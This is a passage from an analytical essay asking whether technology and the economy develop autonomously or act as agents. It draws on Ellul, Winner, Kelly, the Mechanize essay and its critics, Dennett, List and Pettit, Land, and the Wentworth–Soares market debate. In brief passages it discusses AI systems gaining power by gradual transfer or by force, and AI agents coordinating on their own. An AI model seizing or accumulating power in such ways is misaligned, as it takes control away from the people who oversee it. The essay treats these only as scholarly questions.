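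Nearly all of the argument depends on its first step, which has a gap. A method is the most efficient only relative to some list of benefits and drawbacks, and somebody has to draw up that list. Hughes gives the example of missile guidance, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy above all, while other laboratories cared more about reliability and cost, so each could calculate the best design and get a different answer. One reply, suggested by Ellul's fifth step, is that technicians end up drawing up the list too. This happens in some institutions, but the London parishes kept their own list for decades.

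His example for the third step is also weaker than it looks. Ellul held that nuclear research had to produce the atomic bomb before it could produce peaceful power. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. Peaceful nuclear power lacked somebody willing to pay for it, and the American government paid for nuclear research because it was at war.

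A chapter on Ellul's later work, *The Technological System*, makes the related criticism that he plays down the role of governments and companies in starting innovations. The American military funded early electronic computers because it needed ballistic calculations for artillery, and it later funded the network from which the internet grew. Aiming a gun became an urgent problem only once people were fighting, even if Ellul could call it a technical one.

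The second step is accurate in that solving one problem often creates others, which is one way the loop sustains itself. Ellul's further claim that technique must grow ever faster does not follow, because new problems can also become harder to solve.

### Winner on how means reshape ends

The American political theorist Langdon Winner wanted to keep Ellul's observations without treating technique as a force that leaves people no choice. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) first traces how the meaning of the word "technology" broadened. A 1909 dictionary defined it as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961 it meant all the means a people uses to provide itself with material goods, and in ordinary speech it also covered organisations and methods. This breadth makes it hard to test whether technology is out of control.

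Winner therefore describes specific ways people lose control of what they have made. One is drift, in which people introduce many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the combined result is something nobody intended. Another is what he calls the technological imperative. A machine works only under certain conditions, so people who adopt it have to arrange the world around it to provide them. Cars, for example, need roads, petrol stations and traffic laws.

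His most original idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. An organisation with expensive equipment and skilled staff may look for a new mission that would use them, promote demand for what it supplies, or influence the officials who are supposed to set its goals. The electricity companies did several of these things. Power stations cost a great deal even when idle, so a company that had built them to meet demand had a reason to create more of it. According to *American Genesis*, Insull kept cutting prices to raise sales. Hirsh and Sovacool write that utility managers also won over the state regulators, who enjoyed sharing the credit for cheap power.

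In the case of electricity, Winner's reverse adaptation is hard to distinguish from ordinary good service, since customers were pleased to have refrigerators and electric light. When power became more expensive after 1973, growth in its use fell from about 7 per cent a year to about 2.4, so the supposed need for ever more electricity had depended a good deal on its price. Reverse adaptation is clearest when an organisation keeps expanding after its original purpose has gone. Still, Winner's idea shows why control is hard to judge. People who reliably achieve their goals seem to be in control, but they may have acquired those goals from the system that satisfies them.

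### Kelly's technium and Haff's technosphere

Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine *Wired*, looks at technology as a whole, which he calls the technium. In *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), he describes all technologies as one interdependent system, in which people need saws to make hammer handles and hammers to make saw blades. His essay *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* gives four reasons why this system has become partly autonomous. Large systems have momentum. New products create new needs, as mobile phones created a need for chargers. Engineers design machines to run by themselves. And complicated networks organise themselves without a plan, as thousands of bees do when they build a hive.

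These reasons support different conclusions. A missile that steers itself is beyond its operator's control once it is in the air, but it does not follow that governments cannot stop developing missiles. Kelly's evidence for self-organisation includes a computer simulation by the economist Brian Arthur, in which simple logic circuits combined at random into more complicated ones. Similar patterns appeared in run after run. However, Arthur had decided in advance which functions counted as useful, and the program kept circuits that performed them. The simulation is good evidence that designers with the same purposes will arrive at similar devices, but it could not show that the purposes do not matter.

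In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), the geologist Peter Haff compared the world's technology to the atmosphere or the oceans. His "technosphere" includes machines and the people and institutions that run them. Haff proposed six rules for it, including that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems and that nobody can control a system that can behave in more ways than they can. He also proposed that most people must do some of the work that keeps the technosphere running, and that it must provide most of them with conditions in which they can live and work.

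Most people cannot influence such a system individually, but they may be able to do so together, since a group such as a parliament can behave in many more ways than any one of its members. The technosphere's care for people is also less secure than Haff's rule suggests, because it depends on their work being needed.

Donges and colleagues, in *The Technosphere in Earth System Analysis* (2017), called Haff's position extreme because it leaves people so little influence. They proposed to model people and technologies as a network in which each changes the other, so that they evolve together. This surely fits the history of electricity better, since the grid changed people's habits and people's laws changed the grid. But people and technologies could evolve together with almost any balance of influence between them. Donges and colleagues suggested how to study that balance but did not measure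 it.

### How users and makers choose among designs

From the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians went further and tried to explain the technologies themselves by the people who wanted them. They called this the social construction of technology. Its standard example is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and manufacturers offered each group different machines. Young sportsmen liked the speed of a high front wheel, while other riders worried about falling off it. People at the time could not tell which designs would survive. Pinch and Bijker argued that no single bicycle was best and that the outcome depended on the strength of the groups.

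Hughes describes a similar disagreement over how to cool the reactors that made plutonium in the Second World War. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont favoured a gas, because they had experience with it. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water, which the project used. People's training affected which design they thought best.

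Physics still limited the choice. Many cyclists at first saw the air-filled tyre as an ugly way to reduce vibration, but opinion changed when riders who used it began to win races. People had decided that speed mattered, but they had no control over which tyre was faster. Geography can be just as limiting. Robert Fulton tried to introduce his successful Hudson River steamboat on the Mississippi, where its deep hull and low-pressure engine did badly among sandbars and in muddy water. By 1818 local builders had replaced it with broad, shallow boats and lighter high-pressure engines.

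The constructivists are right that a technology can have several workable forms, and that the choice among them often depends on who has influence. But their examples are mostly choices among designs for the same job. Groups disagreed over whether bicycles should have high or low wheels, for example, but they all ended up with bicycles. None of the cases shows a society choosing to do without a much better way of travelling.

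### The evidence from simultaneous invention

*Are Technologies Inevitable?* asks whether people in a parallel world, with a different history since the Stone Age, would also have invented steam engines and the internet. Nobody can test this directly, and the closest substitutes are cases in which people worked separately on the same problem.

Kelly has collected many examples of simultaneous discovery and invention. Six people invented the thermometer, for example, and four astronomers independently discovered sunspots in 1611. When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American scientists in 1974, 62 per cent said that someone else had published their result first at least once. Patents provide similar evidence, but it is easy to overrate. In 45 per cent of the priority disputes that one study examined, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other.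 These cases are not typical of inventions in general, because such disputes arise only when inventors file similar claims at about the same time.

The psychologist Dean Simonton analysed 1,546 discoveries and found that the numbers made independently by two, three or more people followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are almost interchangeable. But the same distribution can be used to calculate how many possible discoveries nobody makes. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average in some period, 37 per cent have exactly one, 18 per cent have two and 8 per cent have three or more, but 37 per cent have none. If the average is three discoverers, only 5 per cent have none. Inevitability is therefore a matter of degree, and it increases with the number of capable people at work. Discoveries are closer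 to inevitable in a modern industry with thousands of engineers than in a science that a dozen people practise.

Most simultaneous inventors had also read the same books, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen in a separate civilisation. Kelly therefore looked at 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had listed as appearing independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be an identical order. When he added the Americas, the correlation fell to 0.85.

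Some of this order was almost unavoidable, since people need thread before they can make cloth. The list also leaves out every technique that only one or two of those three regions invented, which would be the best evidence against a fixed path. Only 22 of the 53 innovations also arose in the Americas. The figures support a common order among the things that several peoples invented, but we cannot infer from them how much each people would have invented if left alone for longer.

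Kelly limits the claim. He thinks that the electric light bulb was bound to appear around the time it did, but that its shape, materials and voltage were not inevitable. The more specific an invention becomes, the more it depends on who makes it and where.

### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, used the same kind of evidence to argue that people do not choose their technological future. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argues that any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival.

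The essay's argument starts from the fact that each invention depends on earlier ones, and usually follows soon after those exist. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The essay estimates that enough computing power to train an AI model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

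When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army, although their history had been separate from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They also reply to the objection that people have rejected some technologies, arguing that bans fail when a technology offers its users quick and overwhelming gains. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were available, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so its absence so far proves little.

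Finally, the essay applies this argument to work. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. It concludes that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them, and that people can only decide whether to hasten the change or wait for others to make it. Barnett and colleagues think people should hasten it, because they expect it to bring great wealth and new cures.

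There are two arguments that technology follows a course of its own. The first is about discovery and relies on the examples of Hall, Héroult and the Aztecs. The second is about adoption and relies on what happens to countries and firms that refuse to use a technology that their rivals use. Simultaneous invention is not evidence for the second argument, because people can all know how to make something and still agree not to make it. How far rivalry prevents such agreements is a separate question.

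The evidence from separate civilisations also supports the essay less than it seems to. Kremer's comparison of regions, described in the section on the growth record, included people who lacked many of their neighbours' tools and had lost some of their own. At the very least, technology develops at very different speeds in different places.

### Replies to the essay

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) answers the essay point by point. Luke Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people, so he too has a commercial interest in the outcome. His best historical example is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long, and moved goods along them without wheels. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow,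 and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He may underestimate how much draught animals matter, but the case shows that a people can have an idea for centuries without using it for the purpose that seems obvious to others.

Drago also argues that governments have changed the order in which technologies arrive. They subsidised solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply by making a lot of it. Barnett and colleagues could accept this case, because they allow that people can choose between energy sources. But the case shows that a substitute may exist only because somebody decided to pay for it early. Drago's other main example, the Moon landings, supports both sides. The American government put people on the Moon decades before a market would have led anyone to go, but nobody went back in the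 fifty years after 1972 because there was little to gain.

Drago's most serious objection is that nothing could refute the essay's thesis. Its defenders can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage, and that any they don't develop offered too little or hasn't had enough time. Barnett and colleagues could answer this objection by saying in advance which technologies offer such an advantage and how long people can resist them. On cloning, they say only that a generation is too short.

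Drago also asks why a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable. This point is weaker, because the essay claims only that recruits can bring it about sooner. But by recruiting them, the company concedes that people can affect the timing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians of technology, Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that influential people's belief in determinism has consequences even if determinism is false. If enough engineers think an outcome is certain, they may stop working on alternatives.

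The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity has not been a very coordinated agent, but he thinks that it may become one, and that a civilisation acting deliberately could choose its path among possible inventions. The historical examples of simultaneous invention all come from a world in which nobody was coordinating research across countries, so they cannot show what would happen if somebody were. However, Kulveit gives little evidence that such coordination is coming, and one reader replied that the people trying to build it had almost no chance of winning the race.

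In the same discussion, Kulveit quotes a comment Barnett wrote about two years before the essay. Barnett had described how people might hand over power to AI systems whose values later drifted away from human values, and he suggested using AI to foresee and prevent this. Barnett answers that he still thinks this is the most likely way for things to go wrong. He objects morally mainly to AI systems seizing power by force, and he would mostly accept a gradual transfer through law and trade. He also doubts that a pause would do much to reduce the danger of violence. These arguments about risks and benefits make sense only if people have some choice.

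*Water Above the Ocean* accepts that automation is inevitable but rejects optimism about it, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work may not treat them well. *Human Agency at Stake* also accepts that automation is coming, but attributes the loss of human agency to inequality.

### What a fixed order of discovery would leave open

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that people everywhere discover the same things in the same order, the dates could vary a great deal. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but biologists ignored them for 35 years, until three researchers rediscovered his work at about the same time. Albert Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks that without Einstein someone else would have found relativity, but at least ten years later. Delays of this length matter if people need the time to prepare. One of Kulveit's readers compared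 the difference in timing to the difference between stopping a car from 60 miles an hour by braking gently and stopping it by hitting a wall.

A discovery does not determine how it will be used. During the Second World War, six teams of physicists, working in secret from one another, derived the formula for the conditions of a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly, citing the historian Spencer Weart, reports that four of the teams treated it only as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the atomic bomb. Although the discovery may have been inevitable by 1940, the United States was not bound to be the country that exploited it.

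The order of discovery is an even poorer guide to who benefits. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent. China produced silk for thousands of years and, according to another of Kulveit's readers, kept the method from spreading west for several centuries after trade along the Silk Road began. By the time it spread, generations of Chinese producers had profited from the monopoly.

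Small differences in timing can also have lasting effects. Drago points out that tools that help people do their jobs sell best while people still have jobs and wages. If machines replace enough workers first, the market for these tools shrinks, and inventors have less reason to improve them. Both kinds of technology might be bound to appear eventually, but the order in which they appear could determine whether people can still afford the tools that help them work.

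## Whether the system as a whole counts as an agent

People often talk, as Kelly and Ellul did, as if technology wanted things, though few mean it literally. If the loop of science, technology and growth is an agent, people who restrict it should expect it to look for ways around the restrictions. It would be more like a burglar, who may try the window or come back with tools after finding the door locked, than like the wind, which a locked door keeps out for good.

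### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the test of agency is prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics. In the design stance, we rely on what a thing is built to do, so we can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

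Dennett argues that this does not include everything, because treating something as a rational agent does not always help us predict what it will do. We choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he says, but how well it works is an objective fact. His example is a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we can predict that it will stay still, but we already knew that. The stance helps far more with people. Someone who overhears a woman on the telephone learning that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner, and asking him to pick up some wine, can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A physicist who tracked every particle could predict the same thing only after an enormous calculation.

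Describing a thing by what it wants works a little even for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett was content to let agency diminish gradually in this way. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a firmer rule, which he called the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and we can describe all of it without mentioning a goal. Suppose another animal digs in one place, stalks in another and steals in a third, prompted by different sights and smells each time. These episodes have nothing in common except that each is likely to bring the animal food. Bennett argues that we are entitled to say an animal wants food only in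 a case like this.

### Stricter and more formal accounts

Many philosophers require more of an agent than a pattern in its behaviour. Christian List and Philip Pettit require states that represent how the world is, states that motivate, and a capacity to act on those motivations in light of those representations. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is stricter still. It accepts that a living thing that merely keeps itself going has a goal, but holds that agency in the full sense also requires adjusting behaviour to things that have not happened yet.

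*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's ideas and measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction that assumes it wants cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. No system can score above 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

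Oddly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. Another oddity is that the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so something as large as an economy could score far higher than a mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior fits all three. Their second difficulty is that if two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This difficulty bears more directly on economies, where billions of people are in that position.

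*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that four common conditions for agency (having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to circumstances) each depend on a choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can count as having 20 degrees as its goal. This seems right, but some choices are more useful than others. Here we want to know what will happen when people try to change the system's course, so the relevant behaviour is how the system responds to those attempts.

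*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes a definition from earlier work that is useful here. An agent is a system that would act differently if it were aware that its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if its switch were rewired to turn on a cooler instead of a boiler, it would still close the switch in a freezing room.

### Seven systems compared

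These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any candidate:

1. Can we draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings?
2. If something blocks the usual route to an end, does the system reach the same end by a new one?
3. Does it act on information about the world, including what may happen later?
4. Do its choices consistently serve one set of aims?
5. Do we predict it better by supposing that it has aims than by a simpler explanation?

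| System | Boundary | New routes | Information | One set of aims | Better prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | fairly clear | only downhill | none | no | no |
| Thermostat | clear | no | present temperature | one, fixed | hardly |
| Natural selection | none | yes, slowly | none about the future | no | sometimes |
| Ant colony | clear | yes | mostly about the present | largely | yes |
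| Company | clear in law | yes | yes, with forecasts | mostly | yes |
| Market | blurred | often | yes, in prices | no | in part |
| World economy | hard to draw | often | yes, but scattered | no | a little |

River water flows downhill, whether or not that takes it to the ocean. If people dam a river, the water rises until it spills round the side, which looks like a new route to the ocean. The Jordan runs into the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, and goes no further, as we would expect if the water were following gravity but not if it wanted to reach the ocean.

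Natural selection is a harder case. Bennett thinks it resembles a mind in the abstract, because very different changes have the same kind of result. When doctors use an antibiotic, some bacteria evolve enzymes that destroy it and others evolve pumps that expel it. But selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a trait that does harm now for its usefulness a thousand generations later. It also has no single set of aims, since it makes foxes better at catching hares and hares better at escaping foxes.

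An ant colony has no leader, yet its foragers find new paths when something blocks the old one, because ants lay scent as they walk and follow the strongest trail. But Argentine ants that have marked a long bridge to food mostly keep using it after experimenters add a shorter one, because the scent on the long bridge is already strong. Still, the workers rarely breed, so they have little to gain by acting against the colony's interests, and an observer can predict much of what they do from the colony's need for food.

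### How a group can be an agent

A company passes all five tests fairly easily. It has accounts and forecasts, and a board that can close one line of business and open another. List and Pettit's theory of group agency is about whether this makes the company an agent in its own right, or whether "the company" is only a convenient name for what its members do.

Their best-known example is a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he owes them if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

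| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority inconsistently holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgements if it treats members equally, accepts any consistent views they hold, and decides every question in the same way, using only their opinions on that question.

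The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the contract and the breach, then drawing the conclusion that follows. It then finds that the defendant owes damages, although two of the three judges think he does not. The court's view is therefore not simply the sum of its members' views. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports List's conclusion that firms, courts and states are agents in a realist sense, because we cannot make sense of what they do without treating them as pursuing goals.

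That conclusion can be disputed, because the judges still do all the thinking, and others have challenged the further claim that groups bear moral responsibility. But the example shows that a group of people becomes agent-like when it has a procedure for finding and removing contradictions. Courts use precedents and written reasons for this, and companies use budgets. Markets have no such procedure. One trader can bet that the price of copper will rise while another bets that it will fall, and the market price does not oblige either to change his mind.

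*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a less demanding standard, under which a group is a collective agent if we can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed, whatever goes on inside it. One example is an actor-critic system in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only for accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither component aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did.

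Something like this could happen in an economy. Investors try to predict which companies will earn profits, and managers try to please investors. Together they could pursue profit more single-mindedly than any of them wants to. Jørgensen and colleagues warn, however, that if every outcome satisfies a goal equally, any system can be described as pursuing it. A goal therefore explains a system's behavior only if it rules some behavior out.

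### The case for capital as an agent

The British philosopher Nick Land has made the boldest claim of this kind. His position, accelerationism, treats the speeding up of capitalism as the central fact of modern history. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which corrects departures from a fixed state. He argues that trade and industry stimulate each other with no fixed state to return to, and that as this feedback strengthens, it depends less and less on anything outside it. "It grows in order to grow", he writes, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master". He has held a similar view for decades. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona quotes Land calling capitalism "an invasion from the future" in 1993, and reports that Land believes capitalism is AI.

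Land has a serious argument, though his prose makes him easy to dismiss. Lê, a philosopher who broadly shares Land's view, states much of it plainly while interviewing him in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better means of production instead of spending them on their owners' pleasures. It also shows which investments were real improvements, because the firms that made them have lower costs and higher profits. Improving production began as a means to human ends, but in effect it becomes the end. We can add that share and bond prices reflect guesses about the future, and that these guesses determine which factories get built. Such a system improves its own capacity to produce and acts on forecasts without needing a planner.

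The way markets respond to government restrictions gives the argument some support. If a government caps the price of bread, queues form, loaves get smaller and some customers secretly pay the baker extra. If it bans trade with a country, goods travel through a third country. If its currency collapses, people use dollars or cigarettes. Each time, exchange continues in another form, which looks much like reaching the same end by a new route.

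The blog post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* argues that markets are already superintelligent. It measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, at which markets easily beat unorganised people. It adds that markets grow exponentially, are hard to align with what people want, and are opaque, since nobody knows everyone who helped make a pencil. But markets could have all these properties without being agents, just as a coral reef is intricate, productive and beyond any polyp's understanding without being one. The post also offers the reassurance that people have survived markets for centuries, but this is weak because those markets could not run without people.

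The other common comparison is with an organism. Biologists call ant colonies superorganisms because their members work together rather as cells do in a body. The American writer Nate Hagens applies the word to the world economy. He describes billions of people and firms seeking income as together forming a mindless creature that lives on energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and must keep growing. The economy does resemble an organism in its metabolism, since output and energy use have mostly risen together. But a body stops growing, and it is more unified than an economy. Nearly all its cells carry the same genes, and it has ways of destroying cells that harm the others by multiplying, whereas a firm that grows by taking business from its rivals gets a higher share price.

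### Whose ends the new routes serve

Another explanation for the evidence about blocked markets is that the traders find the new routes. The customer who slips the baker some money wants bread, and the baker wants the money. The economist Ludwig von Mises traced everything markets do to the decisions of individuals, whereas Friedrich Hayek stressed that order arises in markets without anyone intending it. Lê notes that Land sides with Hayek. A market made up of individual decisions could still be an agent, just as a person is an agent even though the brain is made up of cells. To decide between the two explanations, we need a case in which they predict different things.

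If the economy as a whole pursued growth, it would find a way round any obstacle to growth, whereas if only the traders pursue ends, they will find a way round an obstacle only when one of them, or a few who can strike a deal, would profit by it. Severe recessions are a good test of which is true. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, while factories that could have employed them stood idle and people went without goods the factories could have made. An agent pursuing growth would probably not have left so much unused for years. The traders' separate aims explain this better, since no employer gains by hiring people to make goods that won't sell, even if all employers would gain by hiring at the same time.

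London's electricity supply is a smaller example. Cheaper power was available for a generation, but market forces did not overcome the barrier of parish boundaries.

Rival states also make it hard to see the system as a single agent, because they want incompatible things and destroy one another's factories in wartime. Land accepts a version of this point about firms. 421's profile *Nick Land* quotes him as saying that capital is "essentially capitals, at war among themselves", and he thinks this conflict is how capital advances. In the conversation with Lê, he also grants that property as we know it exists by permission of a political authority, and he thinks a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital could protect itself. This is a large concession, because a system has not escaped human control if a state can still seize its factories from their owners.

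*Exocapitalism*, a 2025 book by Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo, holds that capital is now leaving its human host for computers. Reviewing the book in *Lifted AF*, Wark (2026) objects that capital looks like the only actor when popular movements are weak, and that theories of this kind tend to appear at such times. She also thinks that there is more than one ruling class, some owning factories and others controlling flows of information, and that their strategies are partly opposed. Her point about rival classes counts against the idea of a single agent. Her point about timing explains why people find the theory attractive but does not show that it is false.

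Some of Land's readers think that no evidence could count for or against his claim. According to the essay *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, Land means the statement in its title as an identity, close to a tautology. If so, we cannot use the claim to predict what a market will do next. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his idea of capital, credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism, but finds contradictions in the theory and good reason to doubt that capital is breaking away from human subjectivity.

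### Why consistent people can add up to an inconsistent market

Even if nobody fights, a group of rational people might not behave like one rational person. Economists often write models with a single representative consumer who stands for everyone. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the theory of rational choice does not justify this. Total spending must equal total income, only relative prices can matter, and a small change in prices cannot make demand jump. Apart from these weak conditions, and some technical provisos about prices near zero, total demand can follow any pattern, even if each consumer is consistent.

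An example with two people shows how this happens. A baker brings ten loaves to market and always wants two loaves with each bottle of wine. A winemaker brings ten bottles and always wants two bottles with each loaf.

| Price of a loaf | Baker wants | Winemaker wants | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bottle | 6⅔ loaves, 3⅓ bottles | 3⅓ loaves, 6⅔ bottles | 10 loaves, 10 bottles |
| 2 bottles | 8 loaves, 4 bottles | 2½ loaves, 5 bottles | 10½ loaves, 9 bottles |

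When the price of bread rises, the two of them together want more of it, because the higher price makes the baker richer and the baker is fond of bread. Their joint choices also could not be those of one person with consistent preferences. At the lower price they chose ten loaves and ten bottles, although they could have bought 10½ loaves and 9 bottles with half a bottle's worth to spare. At the higher price they could still have afforded ten of each, but they chose 10½ loaves and 9 bottles.

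The theorem concerns what is possible, and real demand may be much better behaved, as it plainly is for many goods. But anyone who says that "the market wants" something is assuming that the market as a whole is consistent, which does not follow from the consistency of its members.

### Mushrooms and peppers

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents for AI safety, has argued that many capable systems are better modeled as markets than as agents. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, and they debated the question using the example of a market in mushrooms and peppers. The numbers below are adapted from that example.

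Alice and Bob both like mushrooms and peppers, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Alice ranks stocks of food by peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob ranks them by peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. The market holds 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and either Alice or Bob owns practically all of it. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

| Owner | Score before | Score after | Decision |
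| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 18 trillion | 30 trillion | accept |
| Bob | 12 trillion | 5.5 trillion | refuse |

The goods and the offer are the same in both cases, but the market's choice depends on who is rich. The outsider couldn't work out the answer from the market price either. Suppose a mushroom costs three peppers. At that price Alice is content when she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob when he has one and a half. If Alice owns nearly everything, say 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market will accept 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, say 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the market will refuse the same offer, even though the price is still three peppers per mushroom.

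Soares did not see this as much of a problem. Alice and Bob each care about what they themselves get, so the preferences of a market made up of them should depend on who gets what, not only on totals. A gain for Alice and an equal gain for Bob are different outcomes, and an agent may value them differently.

An agent should at least not accept a series of trades that leaves it back where it started but poorer, and competition tends to weed out systems that do. But Wentworth then made a stronger argument, that a proper agent should also not turn down a sure gain, and markets do. Suppose an outsider offers a deal in which Alice loses a dollar and Bob gains three, and Alice refuses. The outsider then offers one in which Alice gains three dollars and Bob loses one, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would be two dollars better off. The market as a whole has missed a sure gain of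 four dollars, although neither Alice nor Bob did anything foolish.

Soares replied that clever traders would not let this happen. They could accept any deal that brought in more than it cost and share the proceeds. Even if they could not pay each other, they could agree beforehand. For example, if a coin toss would decide which of them gained a million dollars and which lost one dollar, both would promise in advance to accept the result. Soares admitted that they need some shared idea of a fair division, which their preferences alone do not provide. He also granted that many real systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses.

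Wentworth seems to be right about today's economy. Two people can easily strike such bargains, but the unemployed and the factory owners of 1933 could not. Companies exist partly to make such bargains among their members, which is one reason a company passes tests that a market fails. Soares's argument applies more to the future. If traders became much better at making and keeping agreements, the market would turn down fewer sure gains and look more like an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible paths to superintelligence, describes hypothetical markets in which vast numbers of AI systems trade through auctions and prices, with results that no participant could understand. Being hard to understand would not be enough to give such a market aims of its own. Whether it had them would depend on how well the AI systems could settle their conflicts.

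### Losing control without an opponent

The world economy is therefore agent-like in some respects. It uses a great deal of information, and if a rule blocks something that people will pay for, somebody will usually look for a way around it. Unlike an agent, it has no consistent aims and cannot act for itself when none of its members profits. Governments that restrict a technology should expect smuggling, relocation and substitutes. They have less reason to expect a concerted defence of growth itself, and they can often find allies among firms that benefit. The American electricity law of 1978, for example, hurt the established companies but helped the owners of small plants.

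The world economy is also not a single agent that anyone can sign a treaty with or threaten with punishment. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a study of AI agents that organised themselves through a message board, notes that after a complex group has acted, observers look for a leader to blame. In the case it describes, even a major coordinator was not the author of the whole project. Markets similarly exist only through what individuals do, yet they limit what each individual can do.

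However, the companies and states within the economy are agents in nearly every sense. They plan, lobby and retaliate. An oil company that fights a carbon tax is much more like the burglar than the wind. Its opponents can name it, negotiate with it and take it to court.

People could be losing control even if the system is not an agent, because they can fail to achieve attainable goals when nothing is working against them. The Canadian government, for example, set quotas to preserve its northern cod, but its scientists overestimated the stock and ministers were reluctant to put people out of work. By 1992 the cod had almost gone, and the government closed the fishery. Some 30,000 people lost their jobs.

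## How competition can set a direction nobody chose

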